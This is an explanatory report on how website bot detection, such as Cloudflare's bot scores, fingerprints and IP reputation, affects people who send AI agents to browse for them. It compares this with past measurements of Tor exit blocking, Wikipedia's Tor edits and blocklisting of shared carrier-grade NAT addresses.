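# How anti-bot defenses affect people who use AI agents on the web

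## How does a website decide that a visitor is a bot?

Anti-bot defenses are systems that websites use to detect automated visitors and keep some of them out. Websites use them because automated programs copy articles and prices in bulk, try stolen passwords on login pages, open fake accounts and sometimes load a site so heavily that it slows down for everyone else. Few site owners need to build their own defenses. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found that a majority of websites use content delivery networks with built-in bot detection. Cloudflare runs one of the largest of these networks.

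Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes an old rule among security teams of treating programs as hostile and people as welcome. An AI agent is software, driven by an AI model, that carries out a task on websites for a particular person, such as comparing flights or buying shoes. Agents fit the rule badly because they are programs acting for customers, so a defense that blocks an agent also blocks the customer. If that happens often enough, the web will work less well for people who use agents than for people who browse for themselves.

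### Crawlers and agents

The word "bot" covers programs that work for different people. A crawler collects pages in bulk for an organisation. Lee's *The age of agents* uses OpenAI's GPTBot as the model of a program that does one repetitive job for the company that owns it. An agent takes orders from an end user and may do varied tasks, such as booking a flight or a restaurant table. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) uses the term "AI assistant crawler" for a program between the two, which fetches a page when someone asks a chatbot a question. Cloudflare's *Changelog* classifies these crawlers as "Agent" because they act in real time for a person. A site owner who uses Cloudflare's setting to block agents therefore also stops chatbots from looking up the site's pages.

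What a website can learn about an agent depends heavily on where the agent runs. A hosted agent works in a browser on the cloud computers of its operator, the company or person that runs the service. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) gives two examples from a Cloudflare position paper, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. The website receives the operator's address and the traits of the operator's machine, but nothing directly from the person who instructed the agent.

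A local agent runs on the user's own computer. It may be a browser extension such as Claude for Chrome, a browser with a built-in agent such as ChatGPT Atlas, or a separate program such as OpenClaw. Its requests go out through the same internet connection as the user's own. Google's slides on its bot-detection service, *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), still described most agents as virtual browsers in the cloud. A year later, Wang and colleagues tested seven agents, five of which ran locally. They chose the seven for their prominence, not as a sample of traffic.

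### How much of the traffic is automated

The most widely quoted count of bot traffic comes from Cloudflare. Its latest precise figure is that bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages. PPC Land, a trade news site, traces this figure to the seven days ending on 5 June, and Rijo (2026) still cited it there at the end of September in *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*. *The Internet has a second audience* (Cloudflare, 2026), published on 30 September, says only that more than half of the traffic reaching Cloudflare customers' sites was automated and that AI agents were the fastest-growing part.

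The 57.4% figure covers requests for HTML pages, as defined in Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*, and comes from the network of one company, which sells bot detection. It counts requests rather than visitors, and a crawler may fetch a million pages while a reader opens five. IBM's *The web's top user?* quotes the IBM researcher Sandi Besen, who observed that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. It also quotes Rynne Whitnah of IBM, who said that scrapers and search indexing had in a sense outnumbered people for a long time. Crawlers make up most of the automated requests. PPC Land gives 50.6% for training crawlers and 10.7% for search crawlers. These must be shares of crawling traffic alone, since together they exceed 57.4%.

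Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) similarly reports that automated programs generated 53% of all web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before. Thales (2026), which owns the security company Imperva, attributes 40% of all traffic to bad bots and 13% to benign automation.

The security company HUMAN found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose 7,851% in one year, to about 80 times its earlier level (Fortune, 2026). This traffic started from almost nothing, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, which discusses the same data, says agents are still a tiny percentage of total traffic.

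### What a request reveals

When a browser requests a page, the server cannot directly identify who or what is at the other end, so it relies on clues. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) sorts these into clues that the client cannot avoid revealing, clues that it sends optionally, and clues that the server records, such as the time the request arrived.

A visitor can't avoid revealing an internet (IP) address, because the server needs somewhere to send its reply. A security company can look up which network the address belongs to, such as a home provider, a mobile carrier or a data centre, and the address's reputation, a score based on past traffic from it. Hosted agents connect from data centres, as does much other automated traffic. The German region of Hesse, which has far more data centres than its population would suggest, accounts for 46.1% of the country's bot traffic,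 according to figures reported by PPC Land.

The next check is the encryption handshake, in which the client and the server agree on how to encrypt the connection before any content passes. The client opens by listing the encryption methods it supports, and Chrome, Firefox and simple scripts each send different lists. Two common formulas, JA3 and JA4, condense the list into a short code that serves as a fingerprint, meaning a set of technical traits that helps to recognise a client. The fingerprint is most useful when it contradicts other information, for example when a program identifies itself as Chrome but sends a list that Chrome never sends.

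A program identifies itself in the headers, lines of text sent with the request. The User-Agent header states the browser and the operating system. Any programmer can change it, yet it has a surprisingly large effect on whether a website blocks a visitor. *Detecting Bot Detection* falsified the headers of an automated Chromium browser and found that header-level signals alone had caused 75% of the blocks the browser met. Much blocking therefore affects software that does not disguise itself.

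Once the page has loaded, its scripts can read the browser's screen size, time zone, fonts, number of processor cores and many other details. *Detecting Bot Detection* found that 46% of sites check for properties that exist only in automated browsers. Hosted agents can look unusual at this stage. When Wang and colleagues examined Manus, a hosted agent, its browser usually reported no installed fonts. Most of the local agents in their study reported the traits of the machine they ran on.

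Finally, websites look at how a visitor behaves. A person types with irregular gaps and often presses the next key before releasing the previous one, while some agents paste a whole line at once or scroll in instant jumps. Cloudflare sells a script called Precursor that tracks such signs throughout a visit. Lee and Elmore report that sessions often pass from human to agent and back, as when a shopper browses and then hands the checkout to an assistant. Such a session can't be classified as entirely human or entirely bot.

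All of these signals are imprecise because, as Cloudflare's engineers acknowledge, the server does not control the client. A scraper can falsify its headers and rent IP addresses on home networks. Legitimate visitors can look unusual because they use a screen reader or because their employer routes all staff traffic through one proxy. Local agents are even harder to identify because they use real browsers with generic User-Agent strings on home connections. Wang and colleagues conclude that IP address and User-Agent cannot separate these agents from people. The signals also don't show a website's operator whether a page will go into one person's summary or into the training data of a model with a million users.

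### From a score to a response

Cloudflare combines the clues into a score from 1 to 99. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a score of 1 means the company is quite certain that a program sent the request, and 99 means it is quite certain that a person did. Scores from 2 to 29 mean "likely automated", and scores from 30 upward mean "likely human".

Several engines contribute to the score. One compares each request with a database of known malicious fingerprints and gives a firm match a 1. A machine-learning model produces most of the higher scores. It uses headers, session characteristics and browser signals to estimate the probability that the client is human, and Cloudflare converts that probability to a score. An optional engine learns one site's normal traffic and immediately gives automated outliers a 1. Scripts in the page check for headless browsers, which run under software control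 without a visible window. A cookie links each visitor's requests, so a single odd request has less effect on an ordinary session's score.

The site owner then decides what to do at each score. An owner who blocks every visitor scoring below 50, instead of below 30, will block more bots but also more people. Cloudflare retrains the model frequently and scores can shift, so a visitor who passed last month may fail this month with the same browser. Because of these shifts, Cloudflare advises customers to review their rules from time to time.

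Besides blocking or admitting a visitor, a site can issue a challenge, a test the visitor must pass before the page loads. The test can be a visible puzzle or a silent check in the browser. A site can also slow a visitor down. In Cloudflare's example, a site that normally allows each client 10 requests per second allows 100 from an address that appears to serve many users before dropping requests.

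A website can also degrade what it serves to suspected bots. Lee and Elmore describe a set of such measures that Cloudflare planned to release toward the end of 2026. One randomly gives suspected bots a block, a challenge or the real page, because a developer whose bot always gets the same refusal can work out what triggers it. Another, AI Labyrinth, leads unauthorised bots into an endless maze of generated pages, gives them a useless summary, or shows them fake prices and stock levels. Lee and Elmore propose a queue for legitimate automation, including shopping agents that a user directs.

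The system puts a shopping agent in a queue or shows it fake prices depending on how it has classified the agent. The difference is serious for the user because a blocked agent can report the failure, but one that reads a fake price may return a wrong answer that looks right.

### Three ways of being turned away

Users usually cannot tell why a website has blocked their agent. *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* (Parvez, 2026) lists three causes: security measures, mistaken detection as a scraper, and manual blocking by the site. This section divides the causes slightly differently, to separate errors from deliberate decisions.

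A detector may misclassify a person with unusual software as a script, or an agent doing a single task as a scraper copying the whole catalogue. Sometimes the cause is a technical fault. Cloudflare's *Changelog* records one in which bot detection could evaluate an internal connection between two Cloudflare services instead of the original visitor, and could wrongly refuse some requests as a result.

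In other cases the detector correctly recognises an agent as automated, but the site wrongly treats automation as abuse. Google's slides state, "Agents are automation, so are guilty by association." For example, Cloudflare's own remote browser service, Browser Rendering, signs its requests cryptographically so that sites can confirm where they come from, and Lee reports that it always receives a bot score of 1. That score is accurate, but a site that blocks all low scores will turn away every user of the service, including those doing nothing harmful, unless the owner has made an exception.

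Some sites block all agents, even well-behaved ones. On domains that have joined its network since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare blocks agents from pages that display ads unless the owner chooses otherwise.

Collateral damage, strictly speaking, is harm to legitimate users from a defense aimed at abuse. This includes misclassification and guilt by association. It excludes a policy of refusing agents, because the agent is the intended target, although the person using it is still unable to complete the task. The distinction is slightly less clear when refusal is the default setting, since an owner who never opens the settings page refuses agents without having decided to. More accurate detection would reduce misclassification, and a reliable way to recognise honest agents could end guilt by association. Neither would help against a policy of refusal, and both would make it easier to enforce.

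### A worked example

In this invented example, a shop receives 1,000,000 sessions, where a session is one visit of any number of pages. People account for 940,000 sessions, abusive bots for 50,000 and legitimate agents for 10,000. The detector flags 95% of automated sessions and 1% of human ones, and the shop blocks every flagged session. The right half of the table shows the same shop after 90,000 of the human sessions have become agent sessions.

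| | Sessions now | Flagged now | Sessions later | Flagged later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 940,000 | 9,400 | 850,000 | 8,500 |
| Abusive bots | 50,000 | 47,500 | 50,000 | 47,500 |
| Legitimate agents | 10,000 | 9,500 | 100,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 66,400 | 1,000,000 | 151,000 |
| Legitimate share of flagged sessions | | 28% | | 69% |

At the start, the shop blocks 66,400 sessions, of which 18,900 are legitimate. Those 18,900 come almost equally from people and agents, even though people are 94 times as numerous. The shop blocks 95% of legitimate agents and 1% of people, so someone who sends an agent is 95 times as likely to be stopped as someone who browses directly.

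After the growth in agents, the detector works as well as before on each kind of visitor. But 103,500 of the 151,000 blocked sessions are now legitimate, so the defense mostly keeps out business that the shop would have wanted. These losses hurt the seller as well as the buyer. Ilya Grigorik, an engineer at the e-commerce company Shopify, said of defenses in general that every extra challenge or false positive can turn a purchase into an abandoned cart (The Next Web, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*).

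A better detector of the same kind would hardly help. If engineers cut the share of people blocked by mistake from 1% to 0.1%, the later shop would block 850 people instead of 8,500, but it would still block 95,000 agents. The share of blocked sessions that were legitimate would fall only from 69% to 67%, and an agent's user would be 950 times as likely to be blocked as a person browsing directly.

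Whether these agents count as errors depends on what the detector is meant to find. A false positive is a visitor that the detector wrongly puts in the class it is looking for. If that class is "abusive", all 103,500 blocked legitimate sessions are false positives. If it is "automated", the 95,000 agents are correct detections, and the seller can truthfully advertise an error rate of 1%.

Real detectors catch some kinds of automation more reliably than others, although the example assumes they catch all kinds equally well. A local agent in an ordinary browser may pass a check that a hosted agent fails, and a site may exempt agents from well-known operators. The 95% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often any actual agent gets stopped.

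## What happened to people who browse through Tor?

Websites faced a similar problem with Tor users long before AI agents. Tor is a free, volunteer-run network that hides people's internet addresses from the sites they visit. Many people use it to get around censorship or avoid tracking, but spammers and scrapers use it too.

Tor Browser sends each request through three relays, which are computers run by volunteers. The first relay receives the user's address but not the website's. The last, called the exit, connects to the website, which receives the exit's address instead of the user's. In 2015 Tor had more than two million daily users and only about 900 working exits, or more than 2,000 users per exit. Tor publishes its relays' addresses because its software needs the list to choose a route, and any website can download the same list. Tor Browser also makes it hard to recognise the same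 visitor on two different sites, so a user's good record elsewhere can't make up for an address with a bad reputation.

A website can block Tor users in two ways. It can block them in advance by refusing every address on the public list of Tor exits. It can also block in response to abuse, using a reputation system that marks down any address from which attacks have come. The second method can block Tor users even if nobody at the website intended to.

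### The first systematic count

Until 2016, the evidence was mostly complaints that frustrated users had collected. *Do You See What I See?* (Khattak, Fifield and colleagues, 2016) reported measurements, most of them made in August 2015.

The researchers first tried to open a web connection to nearly every address on the internet, about 3.66 billion, from four Tor exits and three ordinary university machines. An address that responds to a university machine but not to a Tor exit isn't necessarily blocking Tor, since servers go offline and networks lose data. The set of addresses that responded to the same university machine changed by up to 17% from one day to the next. The researchers therefore narrowed the comparison to 52 million addresses that had responded to all three university machines every day for a week. Depending on the exit, between 1.2% and 2.6% of these never responded to Tor.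 The highest figure is about 1.3 million addresses, which the researchers gave as a minimum. Many belonged to hosting companies such as Rackspace and DreamHost.

The share was 12% to 15% in a looser set of addresses, those that had answered each university machine at least once. Chinese and Iranian internet providers appeared often in this set. The researchers thought that state censorship, which mainly aims to stop citizens from reaching Tor, might also be blocking traffic that comes out of it.

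The team then loaded the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites through every available exit. They counted a site as blocking an exit when it sent a normal page to an ordinary address but an error to the exit. On average, 3.67% of the sites blocked a given exit. No site blocked every exit. About 16 sites blocked more than 60% of exits, about 69 blocked between 10% and 50%, and about 150 blocked fewer than 10%. Roughly a quarter of the sites therefore blocked at least one exit, although a user could often get in by retrying through a different one.

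Checking only whether home pages load understates how hard it was for Tor users to do anything on a site. Google's home page loaded through every Tor exit, but Google refused searches from 23% to 40% of them. Wikipedia let Tor users read articles but not edit them. Bank of America did not let Tor users log in.

To tell the two kinds of blocking apart, Khattak and colleagues looked at which exits each site blocked. A site that copies the public list should block new and quiet exits as readily as old and busy ones, while a reputation system needs time to record abuse before it blocks an exit. The forum 4chan, a Cloudflare customer, blocked mostly old and busy exits. Neither 4chan nor the petition site change.org, also on Cloudflare, blocked any exit younger than about 30 days.

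The researchers also had a longer record, from volunteers whose software had downloaded the same pages with and without Tor since September 2014. In 6.8% of the 1.7 million pairs of downloads, only the Tor request failed. About half of these Tor-only failures came with an error page, and Cloudflare served some 70% of those pages. Yelp refused 96% of Tor requests, which suggests that it used a blocklist. Amazon refused 51% of Tor requests and 53% of ordinary ones, probably because it recognised the volunteers' software as a bot with or without Tor.

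### Blocked on the first day

For *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking* (2017), Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues set up ten new Tor exits in autumn 2016, which let them observe when blocking began. Before the launch, none of the ten addresses was on any blacklist the team tracked. Less than three hours after the launch, all ten were on the Snort IP blacklist. The exits had barely had time to carry any abuse, so the blacklist's publisher was presumably copying Tor's own list of exits.

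Of the 84 blacklists that included any Tor addresses, the team classed only six, or 7%, as listing them in advance. Four of these had labels or names that revealed the policy. The team inferred it for the other two because more than 30% of Tor addresses appeared on them within a day of joining the network. The other 78 lists responded to abuse, but in February 2017, 88% of Tor exits were on at least one such list, compared with 0.3% of the addresses of a large American university.

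Counting lists is a poor measure of what users experience, because thousands of websites may rely on the same list. So the team loaded the front pages of the 500 most popular sites through about 110 exits. They used a full Firefox browser and compared screenshots, which let them also catch CAPTCHAs and block pages that servers sent as normal pages. Sites treated Tor users worse on 20% of page loads. Running a search raised that share by 3.9 percentage points among sites with a search box, and logging in raised it by 7.5 points among sites with a login the team could test.

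The jump from 3.67% to 20% does not mean that blocking grew fivefold, because Khattak and colleagues used a simple script that could not detect disguised block pages. When Singh's team ran that script and its own program on the same day through the same exits, the script detected much less discrimination.

On the first day, 17% to 21% of page loads through the team's own exits showed discrimination. Four weeks later, 24% to 25% did. This suggests that most of the blocking was in place before abuse passed through these exits, and that the later abuse added a smaller part. However, the day before the addresses became exits, they already met discrimination on 9% to 10% of page loads, measured with the older script, so some of the first-day refusals may have had nothing to do with Tor.

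Websites did face real abuse from Tor. The researchers collected about three million complaint emails sent to Tor exit operators. Nearly all of them alleged copyright infringement, mostly through the file-sharing system BitTorrent, and more than a million came from a single sender. These have little bearing on why a shop or a newspaper blocks Tor. Of the 8,370 other complaints, 38% concerned network attacks, 26% attempts to break into accounts or systems, 14% automated scanning, 9% spam and only 1% harassment. The most frequent complainants objected to machines that sent traffic in bulk, which bot detection also looks for.

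The ten new exits drew about 182 complaints a day for every 100,000 people using them at a given moment. This rate may understate the abuse, because one complaint email may describe thousands of login attempts.

Exit operators could do little to get better treatment. Four of the ten exits had a restrictive policy that blocked remote login, chat and some other services to try to reduce abuse. They drew as many complaints as the others and were blacklisted all the same, probably because most abuse travels over ordinary web connections, which an exit has to allow to be useful. A company that runs a hosted agent is in a similar position, since it can't stop its service from loading web pages.

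### Cloudflare against the Tor Project

By early 2016 Tor users were complaining about Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, responded on 30 March in *The Trouble with Tor* (2016). He wrote that 94% of the requests Cloudflare saw from Tor were malicious, meaning automated requests intended to harm its customers, and that 18% of the world's email spam began with a bot collecting email addresses through Tor. According to Prince, Cloudflare scored every IP address by its past behaviour and had never singled Tor out, but Tor's exit relays scored badly. With other browsers, Cloudflare could let a visitor's good record override a bad address, but Tor Browser prevents anyone from building such a record, and Prince thought it would be "creepy" to get around that. He concluded that Tor users would have to put up with some inconvenience, because Cloudflare would not give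 up its customers' security or its visitors' anonymity.

The Tor Project, the non-profit that develops the software, replied within days in *The Trouble with CloudFlare* (2016). It found the 94% figure unlikely and suspected that Cloudflare was counting all traffic from an address as malicious if that address had ever sent spam. It cited outside research which had found that Cloudflare blocked at least 80% of Tor addresses, and that an exit typically acquired a bad reputation after about 30 days and kept it for the rest of the study. Cloudflare objected to the word "block" for what was usually a CAPTCHA. The Tor Project answered that some users met endless loops of CAPTCHAs or an error from the CAPTCHA server, and never reached the page.

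Part of the dispute came from the difference between counting requests and counting users. Prince told eWEEK that 94% of requests being malicious did not mean that 94% of users were, because a few attackers can send an enormous number of requests. Suppose that 990 readers make 60 requests each while ten attackers make 93,000 each. About 94% of the requests are then malicious, although only 1% of the users are. Scores based on an address's traffic would mostly reflect the attackers' requests, but most of the people annoyed by CAPTCHAs would be readers.

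In a 2015 report cited by Singh and colleagues, Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, found that a request from a Tor address was 30 times as likely to be an attack as a request from elsewhere. It also found that visitors from Tor were about as likely as other visitors to buy something. The Tor Project quoted only the second finding. Other security companies estimated much less abuse than Cloudflare did. Distil Networks, for example, classed 48% of Tor requests as malicious, against 38% of requests from elsewhere.

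Some people suggested that Cloudflare let Tor users read pages freely and challenge them only when they submitted something. Prince replied that scraping, click fraud and scanning for vulnerabilities require only reading. His objection is fair and would apply equally to a site that let AI agents read freely.

Cloudflare moved to an easier version of Google's CAPTCHA after Prince put the company's own offices on the blocklist so that staff would experience the old one. It began treating all Tor exits as one group, so visitors who had passed a CAPTCHA did not have to repeat it on the same site when Tor switched exits. It also let customers set a rule for Tor traffic, as they could for traffic from a country. Prince had resisted this because most site owners would have preferred to block Tor entirely. As a compromise, customers on Cloudflare's self-service plans could admit Tor users or show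 them a CAPTCHA, but could not block them outright.

Months after the new rule, Singh and colleagues found in their tests that 80% of the popular sites on Cloudflare still discriminated against at least 60% of Tor exits.

Prince had also proposed two longer-term remedies. One was an anonymous token that would show a site that the visitor had passed a test, an idea that later became Privacy Pass. The other was to give Cloudflare's customers addresses inside the Tor network. Cloudflare launched a version of this in September 2018, which let Tor Browser 8.0 reach a Cloudflare site without passing through an exit. SecurityWeek explained that each such connection carries its own temporary number, so Cloudflare could slow down one abusive connection without affecting the others. Under suitable conditions, Tor users would see no CAPTCHA.

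Within days, a minor browser update apparently brought the CAPTCHAs back. A user named cypherpunks_reply (2018) reported on Tor's bug tracker that Cloudflare kept showing CAPTCHAs to version 8.0.1 of the browser, but not to version 8.0.0. Others discussed the problem in the Tor mailing list thread *Did Cloudflare CAPTCHAs became more agressive lately?* (2018), where one reply said that Cloudflare knew about it and probably had not intended it.

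### What Wikipedia was keeping out

Neither side could show what the blocked visitors would have done if websites had let them in. Wikipedia provides some evidence because it tried for years to stop Tor users from editing and often failed, as its blocking software missed some exits, especially before 2014. Tran, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, found 11,363 edits made to the English Wikipedia through Tor between 2007 and 2018. They compared these with edits from the same months by three other groups: people without an account, people with an account making their first edit, and established account holders.

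| | Tor | No account | First edit | Established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article edits that others reversed, to 2013 | 41.1% | 30.3% | 35.2% | 5.5% |
| Edits that others reversed, after 2013 | 28.2% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 5.7% |
| Edits that reviewers judged not damaging | 70.1% | 72.1% | 64.6% | about 93% |

Editors may reverse a good change simply because it came through a forbidden route, so the first row may make Tor edits look worse than they were. Where editors gave a reason for reversing a Tor edit, 7.6% of the reasons related to the use of Tor or a similar disguise. The last row avoids this problem because four reviewers judged samples of edits without knowing who had made them. They rated Tor users about as highly as other newcomers. The 93% for established editors comes from the study's statistical model. Text that Tor users added also survived later revisions at least as well as text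 from other newcomers.

Tor users behaved worse in one respect. Wikipedia forbids anyone to undo other people's changes to a page more than three times in 24 hours, but a person who can switch IP addresses can evade that rule. The researchers found 30 clear violations among the Tor edits and 13 in the three comparison groups combined. Many of the violators were deleting vandalism warnings that administrators had sent them.

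The people who got through may not be typical of those who gave up at the block page, and lifting Wikipedia's block might attract more vandals. Even so, the study undermines the assumption that a Tor address is a good guide to the quality of an edit. Wikipedia's administrators and bots did little to test that assumption. They banned Tor addresses 45,130 times over the period, citing vandalism in fewer than 2% of cases, and in about 89% of the bans the address had made no edits.

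### Have the blocks come down?

No later study repeats the 2015 and 2016 measurements closely enough to show a trend, but the available evidence gives little sign of improvement. In *Measuring accessibility of popular websites while using Tor*, Pingle and Roos of Delft University of Technology loaded the 1,000 most popular sites through four Tor exits. They counted a site as discriminating only if it treated all four exits worse than an ordinary connection. At least 25.8% of the sites did so on the home page, and 31.7% did when the test included three more pages from each site. These figures are higher than the 20% that Singh and colleagues found with a less strict rule, but the two teams tested different sets of sites. Shops and banks were the worst. Social networks were among the mildest, whereas Singh's team had found them among the harshest, so some large sites may have eased their restrictions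 on Tor.

The most recent evidence comes from *ReporTor*, a 2026 study that collected 119 reports of trouble from people using Tor Browser for their normal browsing. According to Lantern's summary (2026), users still ran into CAPTCHAs that repeated endlessly and sites they couldn't reach because a CAPTCHA server was broken. The Tor Project had described both failures ten years earlier. Several sites that seemed broken sent an error to Tor Browser but loaded normally in Firefox. These reports show that the problems persist, but not how common they are. Measuring that would require a crawler that visits the same sites through Tor, through commercial VPNs and directly, like the one Tippe describes in *Navigating the Web via Tor*.

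Individual blocks do end, and how soon depends largely on how they began. Some of the blacklists that responded to abuse dropped Singh's exits after a few hours or days. Senders announced a temporary block in about 20% of the complaint emails, usually for ten minutes to a week, and a permanent block in 0.2%. A provider can also ease its blocking for all Tor users at once. Khattak and colleagues saw Cloudflare's refusals drop suddenly during their study while other companies' stayed level, and they suspected a policy change.

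Preemptive blocks last as long as the policy behind them, and careless ones can continue after an address has left Tor. Between 2007 and 2009, Wikipedia's administrators typically banned Tor addresses for one to five years. Most of these addresses served as exits only briefly, so the bans also affected whoever used them next. Wikipedia's later software restores access as soon as an address leaves the Tor network. Snort IP similarly kept all of Singh's exits on its list for as long as they ran, regardless of how much abuse each had carried, and dropped them soon after the researchers switched them off.

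## How does abuse by one user cost others who share an internet address?

Tor users choose to share an internet address with strangers, but many more people share one unknowingly because their internet provider or employer set up the connection that way. When one user attacks a website, defenses that target the shared address also restrict everyone else using it.

### How an address gets a bad record

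An address usually gets on a blocklist by sending spam, flooding a website with traffic, guessing passwords or scanning for weaknesses. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) tracked 151 public blocklists for 83 days, split into two periods, in 2019 and 2020. Addresses came off the lists within nine days on average. A few stayed on for all 44 days of the longer period, so some listings may last much longer.

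Many home internet providers regularly give a customer a new address and pass the old one to someone else, so even a short blocklisting can affect a customer who didn't cause it. The researchers found 22,700 blocklisted addresses in ranges where customers' addresses seemed to change daily. These listings lasted three days on average, long enough for an address to pass to one or two other households.

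Cloud companies also reuse addresses. For *Detecting Bot Detection*, the researchers replaced their rented machine after every 1,000 websites and got a new address each time, partly to avoid building up a bad record. Any bad record left on an old address would have passed to the next customer to receive it.

One user's abuse can affect others who are using the same address at the time. Ramanathan and colleagues cite the case of a person who kept meeting CAPTCHAs on sites that use Cloudflare because someone else at the same address was running a spam campaign. The advice on Cloudflare's community forum for people in this position was to get a new address, which many can't do or can't afford.

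Of 65 network operators who answered the researchers' survey, 85% used blocklists and 59% used them to block traffic directly. Only 34 answered the questions about reused addresses, and 56% of them thought address sharing made blocklists inaccurate. The researchers still recommend blocking every listed address during a flood attack, when keeping the site running matters more than wrongly blocking a few visitors. For spam, they suggest greylisting, which delays a suspicious message instead of rejecting it.

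### Who shares an address

IPv4, the older but still widely used version of the internet's addressing system, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so devices often share one. A home router puts a household's devices behind a single address. With carrier-grade NAT, an internet provider puts many households behind one public address, which hundreds or thousands of customers can then use to reach websites. The provider's equipment tracks which reply belongs to which customer, but the website receives only the shared address.

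*Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) measured how common address sharing is. One household's traffic is erratic, while the combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly over the day. The researchers looked for this daily curve in a large content delivery network's logs from July 2025. Tests on known single-customer addresses suggested that the curve appears once at least 50 to 100 customers share an address. Only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses met the criteria, but they sent 41% of IPv4 requests. Their share of requests grew from 36% in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025.

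Internet providers accounted for 82% of this heavily shared traffic. Much of the rest came from VPNs, privacy relays and the security proxies that companies use to route their employees' traffic. Cloudflare points out that an employee may not know such a proxy exists, in which case they can't follow the usual advice to switch it off.

Reputation databases can also mistake ordinary address sharing for VPN or proxy use. Miller's *Sudden surge in CGNAT blacklisting* (2025), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, describes databases suddenly labelling some of an American internet provider's addresses as VPNs or proxies. Most of these addresses served between 32 and 256 customers each. Miller found no record of abuse from them, but the provider had to move about 10,000 customers to other addresses within 72 hours. Other engineers suspected residential proxies, which send strangers'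 traffic through people's home connections, sometimes without the residents' knowledge. Nobody on the list established the cause.

### The chance of sharing with an abuser

Suppose that each user of an address has the same probability, a, of being an abuser, and that one user's conduct has no connection with another's. The chance that none of N users is an abuser is (1 − a)^N, so the chance that at least one is an abuser is:

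1 − (1 − a)^N

If one user in 1,000 is an abuser, the chance that an address has at least one abuser is 0.1% with one user, 39% with 500 and 99% with 5,000. On average, only five of the 5,000 users are abusers, the same rate as elsewhere, but a defense that blocks an address after any abuse will almost certainly block the other 4,995 too.

A hosted agent service can easily reach such numbers. If a service has 100,000 users and 20 outgoing addresses, and each user always gets the same address, then 5,000 people share each address, and each address has a 99% chance of carrying an abuser. To cut that chance to 10%, the operator would have to limit each address to about 105 users, which would require roughly 950 addresses. Giving every task a random address would make things worse, because each abuser would eventually spoil all 20.

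The formula assumes that abusers are spread at random, but they usually aren't. One spammer may open 100 accounts, and if all of them use the same address, the service's other 19 addresses are unaffected. Abusers also prefer services with few checks, so a is higher at those services. An operator can lower it by vetting new customers and closing abusive accounts. Hosted agents also all run the same software, so a fault that makes one agent reload a page hundreds of times could affect thousands of agents on the same day, even if none of their users meant any harm.

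A system that looks at all the traffic from a shared address may treat the address leniently despite one abuser if most of the requests are harmless.

### Is traffic from shared addresses worse?

In a 2025 study, *One IP address, many users*, Cloudflare researchers Giotsas and Fayed used the company's own network to test how abuse by one user affects others who share an IP address. They first had to identify which addresses internet providers shared among customers through carrier-grade NAT, because nothing in a web request reveals this.

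The researchers began with public evidence, including route traces from more than 9,000 measurement devices hosted by volunteers. Each device traced the route from a customer's connection to that connection's public address. If the route passed through a range of addresses reserved for carrier-grade NAT, the customer was probably behind a carrier-grade NAT. The researchers also searched network records for names containing abbreviations such as "cgnat", and subscribed to VPN services to collect their addresses. In total, they found more than 200,000 carrier-grade NAT addresses, about 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and nearly 900,000 addresses that each served a single customer.

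They then trained a machine-learning model to tell the three groups apart in Cloudflare's traffic. Thousands of customers sharing an address use different browsers and visit unrelated sites, whereas a program scanning the web from a rented server may send many requests, but they all look alike. The model also used data on neighbouring addresses, because providers tend to use whole blocks for carrier-grade NAT, while VPN addresses are more scattered. It classified 98% of the test addresses correctly, based on the labels from the public evidence.

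| | Carrier-grade NAT | Other addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of requests labelled as bots | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Mean share of requests labelled as bots | 7% | 13.1% |
| How often websites limited the address's requests | 3 times as often | baseline |

Traffic from shared addresses was no worse than traffic from unshared ones. On average it was better, because some unshared addresses carry only bots, while a shared address nearly always has many people on it. Giotsas and Fayed concluded that Cloudflare's bot detection was not biased against shared addresses. The extra penalties came from rate limits, which Cloudflare's customers set to cap how many requests an address may make in a given time.

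The likely reason is that many people send requests through the same address. Slides from the same project, *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing* (Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, 2025), report that a carrier-grade NAT address sends 16 times as many requests as an unshared one. A shared address will therefore hit a per-address request limit more often, even if each person using it is browsing normally. The threefold difference also understates the harm, since limiting one shared address can affect hundreds of people.

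People who share addresses are more likely to live in poorer countries. North American and European organisations received the largest blocks of IPv4 addresses decades ago, which left fewer for countries that came online later. Giotsas and Fayed found the heaviest reliance on carrier-grade NAT in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, and the most browsers per shared address in Africa. Hsu and colleagues found that heavily shared addresses sent about half of internet providers' traffic in Africa, Asia and South America, compared with 29% in North America and 23% in Europe. Cloudflare's researchers did not publish rate-limiting figures by country, so the greater harm to these regions is inferred from where people share addresses.

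### Blocking by country

Websites also judge an address by its location. Afroz, Javed and colleagues (2018), in *A Bestiary of Blocking*, tried to load 85,421 sites hosted by Cloudflare from five countries, though the American crawl partly failed and covered only 77,935. The table shows how many sites responded with each kind of obstacle.

| Location and connection | CAPTCHA | Automatic browser check | Country block |
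|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, VPN | 1,874 | 1,519 | 257 |
| Scotland, VPN | 309 | 1,091 | 161 |
| Pakistan, home | 746 | 1,111 | 162 |
| South Africa, cloud | 395 | 1,124 | 88 |
| United States, research institution | 257 | 985 | 21 |

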